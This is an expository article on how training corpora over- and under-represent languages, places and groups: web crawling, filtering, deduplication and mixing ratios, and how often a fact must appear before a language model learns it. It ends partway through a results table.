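# Over- and Under-Sampling in Training Corpora and Its Effect on Language Model Behaviour

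## What over- and under-sampling mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that, given some text, produces more. Developers make one by running a learning algorithm over a corpus, a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. The web has far more text about some people, places and languages than about others. Something is over-sampled if its share of the corpus is larger than its share in a stated comparison, such as a census, and under-sampled if it is smaller. Some of these imbalances carry over into the model's own writing, some disappear, and some grow.

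### How a corpus becomes a text generator

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The algorithm feeds the model a stretch of the corpus, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. The algorithm then checks which token came next and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that this token would have had a slightly higher probability. After trillions of these adjustments, the model's probabilities follow the frequencies of the corpus fairly closely. If "he" follows "the surgeon said that" far more often than "she" does in the training text, the model will give "he" the higher probability there.

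*Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on the Motif 3 model, describes training on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of them from a collection released by the chipmaker Nvidia. The developers began with 19 datasets, expanded to 57, and kept changing how heavily they drew on each one during training. A source's mixing ratio is the fraction of training text that comes from it, and developers set it on purpose. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's raw number of tokens, the number of passes the training run makes over them, and the resulting share. A source of 10 billion tokens with four passes contributes 40 billion tokens to training, and a source with zero passes contributes none. Over-sampling therefore results partly from what people happen to put on the web and partly from routine engineering decisions.

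Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers and human or machine judgements about which of two answers is better. This adds a second sampling problem to the one in the corpus, because the people behind this material can be few, unusual, or both. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used preference dataset produced by 28 annotators at Peking University, and a volunteer project, OpenAssistant, in which 89.1% of annotators identified as male and the median age was 26.

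Given a prompt, the trained model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Suppose that after "The nurse picked up" the model gives "her" a probability of 0.7, "his" 0.2 and "their" 0.1. Over a thousand runs, about 700 of the nurses will be women. Every later token depends on this draw, so a nurse who picks up "her" bag in the first sentence will be a woman for the rest of the story.

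### Sampling bias, and why the web fits it badly

The word "sampling" comes from statistics, where it has a more precise meaning. A statistician starts with a population, the full set of people or things being studied. The sampling frame is the list or procedure that makes members available for selection, such as a voter roll. Sampling bias arises when some members are more likely to be included than others and the analysis ignores the difference.

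The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936 is the standard example of a large but unrepresentative sample. The American magazine collected more than two million postal replies from its own readers, registered car owners and telephone users, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won easily, and George Gallup's organisation predicted the result correctly with about 50,000 respondents. Car and telephone owners were richer than the electorate and leaned Republican, so more replies from them would only have made the magazine more confident in the wrong answer. Likewise, the size of a 12.5-trillion-token corpus is no evidence that it is balanced.

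Statisticians can correct a known imbalance in a sample by weighting. If a sample from a population with equal numbers of men and women contains 20 men and 80 women, they count each man 2.5 times and each woman 0.625 times. The US National Center for Health Statistics deliberately over-samples minority groups to get precise estimates for each, then uses weights to restore the true proportions in the national totals. Developers who run a German source through training several times also over-sample deliberately, but they don't weight it back down because they want the extra German to count. Weighting can't correct for a group that had no chance of being included, because the sample has no members of that group to weight.

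Over- and under-sampling presuppose a population, and linguists who built corpora by hand often had one. *LScDC-new large scientific dictionary* (2019) explains that the LOB corpus was meant to represent written British English published in the United Kingdom in 1961, across 15 categories of text. The national corpus of Welsh began with an explicit sampling frame for speech, writing and electronic messages, although *The National Corpus of Contemporary Welsh* (2020) acknowledges that a finished corpus rarely matches its frame because of problems with permissions and access. Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that feeds most large corpora, had no such frame. Its crawler follows links from a set of starting addresses that volunteers first gathered in 2008, and Ziems and colleagues state that the result is not a random sample of the internet.

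A random sample of the internet would not settle what counts as over- or under-sampling, because it is unclear why the internet should be the population. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Web as Corpus*, Kilgarriff and Grefenstette (2003) asked, "representative of what?" If the answer is "English as people use it", someone has to decide whether a newspaper article with one writer and several hundred thousand readers counts once or several hundred thousand times, and whether an agency report reprinted in a hundred papers is one piece of writing or a hundred. Speech is probably orders of magnitude more common than writing, and almost none of it is on the web. Kilgarriff and Grefenstette concluded that the web represents nothing but itself, and that other corpora do no better "in any well-understood sense".

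Even very large training sets seem to be samples that leave things out. *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) quotes an anonymous reviewer who argued that training sets are now so large that they amount to "the entire data universe". The paper replies that they do not contain everything anyone says or writes, because access to technology is unequal, so is the power to defend one's privacy or copyright, and huge volumes of talk sit inside closed platforms such as Facebook. This does not establish what web corpora ought to contain. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) distinguishes the population that generates the training data from the target population to which a model will later apply. A national statistics office can define both, but for a general-purpose assistant the target is whatever its users happen to ask.

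The statement "this corpus under-samples Nigerians" is incomplete without a reference distribution, which is the set of shares the corpus is compared against.

### The representation ratio

With a reference distribution in hand, the arithmetic is short. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, define the representation ratio as

R = p / p*

where p is a group's observed share and p* is its share in the reference distribution. They applied it to characters in stories that models wrote, but it works equally well for mentions in a corpus. Take an invented group that makes up 14% of a country's population and receives 2% of the mentions. Its ratio is 2 / 14, or 0.14: the group gets about a seventh of the mentions that proportionality would give it. A ratio of 1 means proportional representation, and anything above 1 means over-representation.

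Medical researchers use the same fraction to check who takes part in clinical trials. *An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* treats values below 0.8 as under-representation and those above 1.2 as over-representation. These cut-offs are a convention, and studies of language models need not use them.

A ratio doesn't show how large a group is. A group with 0.7% of the population and 0.1% of the mentions also has a ratio of 0.14, but its gap is 0.6 percentage points (pp, the difference between two percentages), while the larger group's gap is 12 pp. A few extra mentions can change the smaller group's ratio a lot, so it helps to read the ratio and the gap together.

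Researchers take p* from one of three sources. The first is real-world data, usually a census; Shieh and colleagues used the US Census for most groups. The second is the training corpus, which shows whether a model has reproduced the skew in its training text or changed it. The third is an equal share for every group. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of tests, uses equal shares, so a model counts as unbiased only if it mentions the groups at the same rate. Its score is half the sum of the absolute gaps between observed and equal shares, rather than a ratio. With two genders, the score runs from 0 to 0.5, and a model whose gendered words are 70% male and 30% female would get 0.2.

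The choice can reverse the verdict. Imagine five groups, so that an equal share is 20%, and a model that has written a large batch of stories. For three of the groups, with invented figures:

| | Share of population | Share of corpus | Share of stories | Ratio to population | Ratio to corpus | Ratio to equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 80% | 75% | 1.25 | 0.94 | 3.75 |
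| Group B | 14% | 2% | 4% | 0.29 | 2.00 | 0.20 |
| Group C | 5% | 6% | 8% | 1.60 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

Group B's share of the stories is twice its share of the corpus but less than a third of its share of the population. Someone checking the effect of training will therefore conclude that it improved Group B's representation, while someone comparing the stories with the country will find most of the group missing. Both conclusions are correct, as is the finding that Group C is over-represented by the first two standards and under-represented by the third.

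*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) gives a more natural example, in which a researcher asks a model for many synopses of a sitcom about a young professional in New York and records whether each protagonist is a man or a woman. The researcher can compare the results with an even split or with the split in a large collection of Netflix sitcoms. The second comparison uses human work as a stand-in for the training corpus, which is often the best anyone can do because many developers do not disclose their training data.

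Two further terms, amplification and erasure, depend on the reference distribution. Amplification is a skew in the outputs that exceeds the matching skew in the corpus, so detecting it requires comparing the two. In the table, Group A's advantage is slightly smaller in the outputs than in the corpus, so it is not amplified. Erasure means that a group or place appears far less often than the reference distribution implies, or not at all. Which of the three standards is right is a separate and partly moral dispute.

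### Knowing less, mentioning less, treating differently

Under-sampling can show up in a model's behaviour in at least three ways, and they come apart.

A model may answer questions about a group, or in the group's language, less accurately than it does for other groups. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "capability fairness" for performance that is equal across groups or differs with good justification. It is the easiest of the three to test, since the questions have right answers.

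A model may also mention a group less often when the prompt doesn't ask about it, even if the model can answer questions about the group accurately. For example, it could pass an exam on the history of the Muscogee Nation and still never put a Muscogee character in a story. Shieh and colleagues searched 500,000 short stories from five 2023 models, including ChatGPT 4 and Claude 2.0, for the names of Native American and Pacific Islander nations, and found that most of the names never appeared. The prompts asked for American characters, which explains some of the missing Pacific states but none of the missing Native nations.

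Finally, a model may treat a group differently when the group does appear, and counting mentions alone would miss this. In the same stories, when the prompts described classroom scenes with students of equal standing, the five models together used the name Maria 550 times and Sarah 11,699 times. When the prompts asked for a star student helping a struggling one, Maria appeared far more often, but 13,580 times as the struggling student and only 364 times as the star.

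*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) uses Barocas and colleagues' distinction between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when members of a group lose access to opportunities or resources such as jobs, loans and housing. For example, a hiring tool might steer speakers of a stigmatised dialect towards less prestigious jobs, a tendency that Ziems and colleagues also report in language models. Representational harm occurs when a system's output affects how people see a group and so its standing in society, as when a search for "doctor" returns mostly pictures of men. Rauh and colleagues observe that representational harm often contributes to allocative harm. None of the benchmarks they reviewed in 2022 measured allocation directly, so the link between skewed stories and lost jobs was mostly inferred.

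Researchers disagree about whether a low count is itself a harm. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) define the harm as the entrenchment of a social hierarchy in the world, and treat the model's output as the behaviour that causes it. For them, an utterance erases a group when it makes such a hierarchy look simpler than it is, as in a flat denial that bisexuality exists. A story whose hero happens to belong to the majority makes no such denial. They designed their scheme for individual behaviours rather than distributions, though they expect it to extend to distributions, and they grant that erasure is hard to spot because it so often consists of an absence. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) uses "erasure" for groups that are statistically invisible across a model's outputs. A representation ratio can measure erasure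 in this sense, but that leaves open how much harm follows.

### One answer and a million answers

Rauh and colleagues distinguish instance harm, such as a slur, which is visible in a single output, from distributional harm, which exists only across many outputs. Their example is the sentence "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself, though a model that makes nearly every doctor a man may be harmful. A single answer cannot reveal a skewed distribution, because a model could give that answer half the time or almost always. The number of answers needed depends on the size of the skew.

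The word "scale" can be confusing here because it refers to three separate quantities. Model size is the number of parameters, and it affects how much a model retains about rarely mentioned things. The number of outputs tested determines which skews a researcher can detect. Shieh and colleagues collected 100,000 stories from each model, and Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 650,000 from 23 models in ten languages. The number of people served determines how much a skew matters, but not whether it exists or whether a test can find it. Khan Academy, for example, had an estimated 100 million or more users when it launched a tutor built on ChatGPT 4 in March 2023.

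Suppose the invented group with 14% of the population supplies 2% of the main characters in a model's stories. If the model writes a million stories a day, each with one main character, the group gets 120,000 fewer characters a day than its share of the population would give it. A million human authors would have prejudices too, but different ones, and some would cancel out. A single model's stories all come from the same probabilities, so its bias does not cancel out in this way, and a reader who sees three of the stories cannot detect it.

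## How web corpora come to over- and under-represent people, places and languages

Most of the imbalance in a web corpus exists before anyone collects the data, because some languages and countries have far more web pages than others. Developers then take a crawl that covers part of the web, keep the languages they want, remove pages that look offensive or badly written, delete duplicates, and decide how heavily to use each source. Every step changes the shares of people, places and languages in the corpus, and a later step sometimes reverses the effect of an earlier one.

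### Who writes on the web

*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl with its share of the world's speakers. Dividing the first by the second gives a representation ratio:

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
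| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.17 |

English has by far the most pages, but Japanese and German have more for their number of speakers. Arabic has about a sixth of the pages it would have if pages were proportional to speakers. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives newer figures, from the July 2026 crawl: English 40.58%, Turkish 1.35%, Persian 0.70% and Arabic 0.65%. Arabic has fewer pages than Persian despite having several times as many speakers, so the number of speakers is a poor guide to the number of pages. All these figures count pages, but models train on tokens, and a language with unusually long pages will have a larger share of tokens than of pages. The survey firm W3Techs counts websites rather than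 pages and puts English at 49.6%.

Places are harder to count than languages. Common Crawl groups pages by web address ending, and in its crawls of early 2026, European endings such as .de and .fr accounted for 29.70% of pages, Asian ones for 8.89%, South American ones for 2.97% and African ones for 0.61%. Germany's .de alone had about seven times as many pages as all African endings combined. Another 44.95% of pages end in .com or .net and could come from anywhere, so Africa's true share is probably higher than 0.61%, but these statistics don't show what it is.

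The same statistics go back to 2009, and some of the changes are too fast to reflect changes in the web itself. The European share rose from 4.69% in 2015 to 21.49% in 2017, and most of that increase must come from how Common Crawl chose what to fetch.

The supply of text in a small language can depend on a single organisation. *Infini-News* (2026) covers ten years of Common Crawl's separate news crawl, in which English, Spanish, Russian, German and Italian each have millions of articles a month. The low-resource languages it plots have between ten thousand and a million times fewer. In some months the crawler finds only one publisher in such a language, or none.

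### What the crawler reaches

Common Crawl's archive for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. The crawler knows of many more addresses than it can visit, so it needs a rule for choosing, and the main one is a measure called harmonic centrality. For a given website x, take every other site y from which a reader could reach x by following links, find the smallest number of links needed, d(y, x), and add up the reciprocals:

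H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

A site scores well if many others link to it, or link to the sites that link to it. For example, a site with direct links from three others, and six more sites two links away, scores 3 × 1 + 6 × ½ = 6. A newspaper in a small language will tend to score badly, even if everyone who reads that language reads it, because there are few other sites to link to it.

Ostendorff (2026), of the Common Crawl Foundation, tested this rule in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* by simulating a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of a sample of about three million pages. Visiting sites in order of harmonic centrality reached roughly half as many top-level domains (endings such as .de or .ke) as visiting them in random order. The ranking did little to improve quality. Depending on the quality measure, the ranked crawl found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality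 pages as the random one, while a crawl based on advance knowledge of which sites were good would have found 4 to 8 times as many. The simulation could only use pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it probably understates how much the ranking leaves out.

The ranking also affects which pages reappear in later crawls. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026) reports that the crawler repeatedly revisits a core of well-linked pages, while other pages appear in some crawls and not in others. A developer who combines many crawls will certainly get the core pages, but which other pages they get depends partly on chance.

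The crawler may add little to the skew already present on the web. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with the million most visited websites. The mix of languages and subjects was broadly similar, though the crawl had more German and less pornography. But the most visited websites are a lenient benchmark for a crawler that favours well-linked ones, and the comparison doesn't show how the crawl treats the rest of the web.

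The Common Crawl Foundation wants its archive to be representative in "Language, Community, and Culture" (Skrenta, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*), and has asked volunteers for starting addresses in languages other than English. Vaughan, an engineer at the foundation, counts 67 contributors and more than 4,700 addresses since October 2024. Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but the effort is still small compared with an archive of two billion pages.

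Website owners can also refuse crawlers by listing them in a file called robots.txt, and Common Crawl's crawler complies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files in September 2025 and found that 9.5% of the top million sites refuse Common Crawl. They also examined 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for accuracy. Of the outlets with high ratings, 55.4% refused OpenAI's training crawler, against 3.7% of those with low ratings. The refusal rate was 58.0% for politically neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones.

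These refusals may already have affected the corpora. In FineWeb, a large English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, the share of tokens from highly rated news outlets fell from 0.46% in the 2020 portion to 0.26% in the 2025 portion, while the share of hyperpartisan material grew by 29% on the right and 19% on the left. The timing is consistent with an effect of refusals, but two snapshots can't separate that effect from other changes in the web or the crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that the share of FineWeb tokens that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. The effect on any particular commercial model is even less certain, because some outlets treat developers differently. The *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, for instance, gave OpenAI access under licensing deals while refusing its competitors.

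### Language identification

A crawler fetches pages without identifying their language. Common Crawl labels them with a program that recognises 160 languages, so a page in any of the several thousand others gets a wrong label or none. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a multilingual test for language models, warns that Common Crawl's figures probably undercount languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. The published shares are therefore least reliable for the languages with the smallest shares. In February 2026 Common Crawl and several language communities released *CommonLID* (2026), which tests language-identification programs on real web text in 109 languages.

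Developers of English corpora use the same kind of program to remove pages in other languages. It scores each page on how likely it is to be in English, and the developers pick a cut-off. In *about language distribution*, the developers of one open corpus told a user, Leon-Leee, that they kept only pages scoring at least 0.65. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that a cut-off like this would remove all non-standard and minority English. "All" is surely too strong, but the cut-off could plausibly remove more of this English than of standard English, because a program trained on standard English will give other varieties lower scores. For example, a Nigerian forum post in English with a few Yoruba phrases might score 0.6 and be discarded.

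Dolma 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its Olmo 3 models, is one of the best-documented recent corpora. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl crawls, then removed 84.6% of them using simple rules about length, symbols, spam and repetition, together with a filter that kept only English. The language filter probably accounts for a large part of the loss, because more than half of Common Crawl's pages are not in English.

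A corpus like this contains almost no Arabic, so Arabic's ratio of 0.17 is irrelevant to it. For people and places that the web covers mainly in Arabic or Swahili, the corpus keeps only what someone wrote about them in English. English-only pages also contain more AI-written text than bilingual ones, by 12.7 percentage points in August 2026 according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

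### Word blocklists

A crude way to remove offensive text is to delete any text that contains a word from a list. The makers of C4, a 2020 corpus, did this with a list of sexual terms. By 2021, other researchers had shown that such lists also remove sex education and harmless writing by gay and transgender people. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the C4 list removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. The paper also finds that newer open corpora often under-represent and misrepresent this variety.

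Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters: the C4 list, a list of slurs and two trained classifiers. They picked out sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin from about 103,000 English documents in a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The slur list flagged a smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than cisgender mentions (5.7%) because it has no slurs aimed at transgender people.

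These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they don't measure the chance that a sentence about a woman gets deleted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus has 1,000 sentences about women and 1,000 about men, and that the C4 list flags 61 of each. If the four filters together flag 100 of the sentences about women and 130 of those about men, the audit's figures would be 61% for women and 47% for men, even though the list flags both groups at the same rate. The real gaps may well reflect unequal deletion, which would fit the earlier findings about C4, but this design can't establish that.

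The audit clearly shows that the choice of filter matters. The C4 list flagged 99.3% of the Central American mentions in this set, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4% of the same passages. A figure that high deserves some suspicion. The researchers analysed any region with at least 50 sentences, and a few near-identical pages could dominate a group that small.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One such sentence comes from a description of fictional characters, including a drag queen modelled on the activist Sylvia Rivera. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the automated systems disagreed on them, so the error rate on ordinary flagged text is probably lower. Two students are also too few to represent readers in general. Even so, the true rate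 could be well below 88.5% and the filters would still be inaccurate.

Word-list filters may matter less than they did in 2020. The Olmo 3 developers describe blocking known pornography and spam sites by address, which does not remove a sex-education page on an ordinary site.

### Quality filters

Quality filters usually favour web pages that resemble text the developers consider good. Developers collect examples of such text, train a small classifier to tell them apart from ordinary web pages, and use it to score every page. Their choice of examples therefore determines whose writing the filter favours. Ziems and colleagues report that filters modelled on Wikipedia and on pages popular with Reddit users favour writing from wealthier, more educated and more urban places.

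The Olmo 3 developers chose different examples of good writing: collections of instructions and answers, explanations from a Reddit forum, and conversations with chatbots. Their classifier gives higher scores to pages that read like a helpful answer, so it probably scores the minutes of a village council lower, even if they are carefully written.

Two quality filters can score the same websites very differently. Ostendorff scored websites with ten classifiers, all trained on English examples. The classifier from DCLM, an open data project, gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. A classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus instead scored English sites higher, at 0.49 compared with 0.37 for non-English sites. Neither score is good evidence of the quality of a page in Thai. A developer who applied one of these filters to all languages at once would unintentionally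 shift the language balance, in a direction that depends on the filter.

Ostendorff also found that roughly half of the variation in scores (43% to 62%, depending on the classifier) was between websites, not between pages of the same site. So a quality filter tends to keep or drop much of a website together. A community that does most of its writing on two or three forums could lose nearly all of its text from the corpus.

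*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) counted how many mentions of people each filtering method removes and found that most of the toxic text survived the quality filters. These filters also affected mentions of men most, which the removal of abuse cannot explain, since most of the abuse remained. Filters do not all skew a corpus in the same direction, so the skews in a corpus that has gone through several filters may partly cancel.

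The Olmo 3 pipeline reduces one form of the problem. Its developers sorted web pages into 24 topics and ranked them by quality within each topic, in 20 tiers, so a page about fashion is ranked against other fashion pages and not against pages about physics. In principle, they could have done the same by country or dialect, but they would first have needed a classifier that recognises these reliably.

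### Deduplication

The web contains many copies of the same documents, and repeated crawls add more. The Olmo 3 developers first removed exact copies, which reduced the corpus from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They then removed near-copies, such as the same article under a different site's header, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they searched inside documents for repeated passages of 500 bytes or more and removed them, which cut another 14% of the text.

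Kilgarriff and Grefenstette asked whether an agency report in a hundred newspapers is one piece of writing or a hundred. Deduplication treats it as one. Whether a group's share of the corpus grows or shrinks as a result depends on how much of its coverage consisted of copies. For example, one town might have 1,000 pages, made up of 900 reprints of one agency story and 100 original articles, while another has 1,000 different blog posts. After deduplication, the first town has 101 pages and the second still has 1,000. The first town may have been in the news far more, but the corpus no longer reflects that.

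*Olmo 3* cites evidence that documents with more copies tend to be better, which makes the number of copies a weak signal of quality. The developers accepted losing this signal because they planned to reintroduce repetition later, for pages that their own classifier scored highly. Repetition would then depend on the classifier's scores rather than on how often a page had been copied on the web.

### The final mixture

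After cleaning, developers set the mixing ratios. If a source has a fraction s of the available tokens and the training run passes over it k times, its mixing ratio is

s × k / Σ(s × k)

where the sum runs over all sources. Take a source with 0.5% of the available tokens, and suppose the run repeats it four times and sees everything else once. Its share becomes 0.5 × 4 / (99.5 + 2), or 1.97%. If the developers also discard half of everything else, it becomes 2 / (49.75 + 2), or 3.9%. Thinning out the large sources raises the small ones just as repetition does, and it is easier to overlook.

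*Olmo 3* publishes the figures needed to check this for a real corpus. The last column divides the tokens used in training by the tokens available:

| Source | Available tokens | Share of available | Share of training | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 6.89% | 3.0 |
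| Maths web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.37% | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX format | 21.4 billion | 0.23% | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Maths pages have seven times their natural share, and code has nearly five times. Wikipedia's share is small and was not increased. It was similarly small in OLMo 2's training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 95% of those tokens came from the web and under 0.1% from Wikipedia.

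The Olmo 3 developers set these shares by training many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and testing how well each one predicted the correct answers to a set of questions. From the results they estimated how any other mixture would perform, then searched for the best one that repeated no source more than about four to seven times. They had chosen the tests to prioritise science, medicine, maths and code. The procedure gives no extra weight to a source that would help a model write about Samoa unless that source also improves results on the tests. The developers used the same procedure to set the shares of the 24 web topics, so their choice of tests also affected the mix of topics within the web text.

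Other openly documented models were trained on quite different mixtures. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) puts the web share at 79.8% for SmolLM3 and 92.6% for Marin, and the code share at 12.0% and 6.1%. Reusing a published corpus doesn't guarantee identical training text. *SwaFlow* (2026) reused the Olmo 3 corpus but skipped the removal of repeated passages, because the published files mark the passages but don't include instructions for cutting them. This left in repeated passages from 14.3% of the web documents, amounting to only 1.63% of their bytes.

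Developers can use the same tools to change a language's share of the corpus. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* describes a training mixture that expands 16.35 trillion raw tokens to about 23.05 trillion by repeating sources. German makes up 7.2% of the result, whereas all languages other than English together made up 5% of the Nvidia mixture that the developers started from. German speakers already had 3.6 times their proportional share of Common Crawl's pages, so the new mixture over-samples German further relative to world population, though 7.2% may still be too little for a model meant for German users.

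### What outsiders can check

Anyone can search an open corpus. The infini-gram index counts how often a phrase occurs in trillions of tokens, and *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used it to search the Pile (383 billion tokens) and Dolma 1.7 (2.6 trillion). Other researchers have counted how often men and women appear with each occupation in Dolma. These counts are exact, but the corpus may differ from the data a model was trained on. *Who Put the I in AI?* cautions that Dolma 1.7 is only a stand-in for the mixture that OLMo 2 trained on, and the Olmo 3 table shows that a source's share can change several-fold between the available text and the training run.

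The public usually cannot search the training corpora of the leading commercial models, but Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must complete it before they put a model on the EU market.

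The form asks for the types of data, their overall size and the main collections. Providers must also list the websites they took the most data from, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. This can reveal that a model trained on Common Crawl, or that a particular newspaper was among its largest sources. The form requires less detail than the table for Olmo 3 gives. A provider can name its sources without giving the number of passes over each one or the text that each filter removed, and the Commission allowed for trade secrets, according to ISMS.online's *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*. A list of the largest websites also gives the least information about small ones, where text from under-sampled languages and communities often appears.

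## How often something must appear before a model learns it

A model will almost certainly learn a fact that appears in its corpus a million times, and will usually fail to learn one that appears once. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the model's size, what else the corpus contains and, in the newest models, how someone asks the question.

### Arithmetic and trivia

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for effects of frequency in arithmetic, where in principle there should be none. A system that knows how to multiply should handle 23 as well as 24. They tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, whose corpus (the Pile) is public. Its accuracy at multiplying by 24 differed from its accuracy at multiplying by 23 by more than 20 percentage points, and across all the numbers tested, the more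 common ones did better. To summarise the pattern they defined a performance gap:

Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J-6B answered 35.9% of multiplication questions correctly, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common numbers than for the least common. It must therefore have answered at least 77.6% correctly for the most common numbers and at most 22.4% for the least common. On addition, it answered 88.2% correctly overall, and the gap was 16.8 percentage points. Even the least common of these numbers appear millions of times in the Pile.

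This is only a correlation, and some of the gap probably reflects difficulty, since common numbers include 10, 20 and 50, which are easy to multiply. The gap nearly disappeared when the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, so a simple enough rule seems to work regardless of how common the number is.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied facts rather than numbers and addressed causation. For each trivia question, they counted the documents in the corpus that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. The count is rough. In a hand check of 300 documents, 60% contained something relevant to the question.

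Models might do worse on rare facts because those facts are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this against human annotators, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But the annotators had the relevant text to read, so their results show that the rare questions were easy to answer from the text and leave open whether the facts were easy to remember.

Kandpal and colleagues got much stronger evidence from a retraining experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions with few, because the first model already got most of those wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training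 overall, but that alone would not explain why accuracy fell more on questions that lost more documents.

They also compared five corpora and found that the document counts for the same questions had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in C4 is usually rare in the Pile and Wikipedia too, so a developer who switches to another English web corpus will mostly get the same gaps.

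In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) repeated both kinds of test on a set of models built for such comparisons. The models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. The link between frequency and accuracy appeared only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, and only after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through. Biderman and colleagues call it an emergent property of larger models. A simpler possible explanation is that the smaller models got nearly everything wrong, so their accuracy could not vary much with frequency. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between common and uncommon numbers grew during training.

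Word frequency can matter in very small models if the test is easy enough. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested models of around 150 million parameters trained on only 10 million or 100 million words. Each model had to prefer a sensible sentence, such as one about a cat sleeping on a mat, to the same sentence with "boat" in place of "cat". Accuracy rose with every step up in word frequency. The models trained on the larger corpus also did better on words that appeared the same number of times in both, so the rest of the corpus helped them work out what those words meant. Other text doesn't help a model learn an arbitrary fact like a stranger's date of birth, and instead competes with that fact for space in the model.

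### Biographies of people who do not exist

Gu and colleagues ran the cleanest study of this competition. They invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They stated these facts in short template sentences, varying the order and wording. They then mixed the biographies into educational web pages from FineWeb, at a mixing ratio r, and trained models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters on the result.

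To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence ("Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is") and accepted only the exact answer. A model can't work out a random birth city from anything else it knows, so a correct answer is good evidence that it memorised the fact. After 32 billion tokens of training, the results were:

| Model size | Number of biographies | Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
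| 70 million | 320,000 | 0.10 to 0.25 | Near zero |
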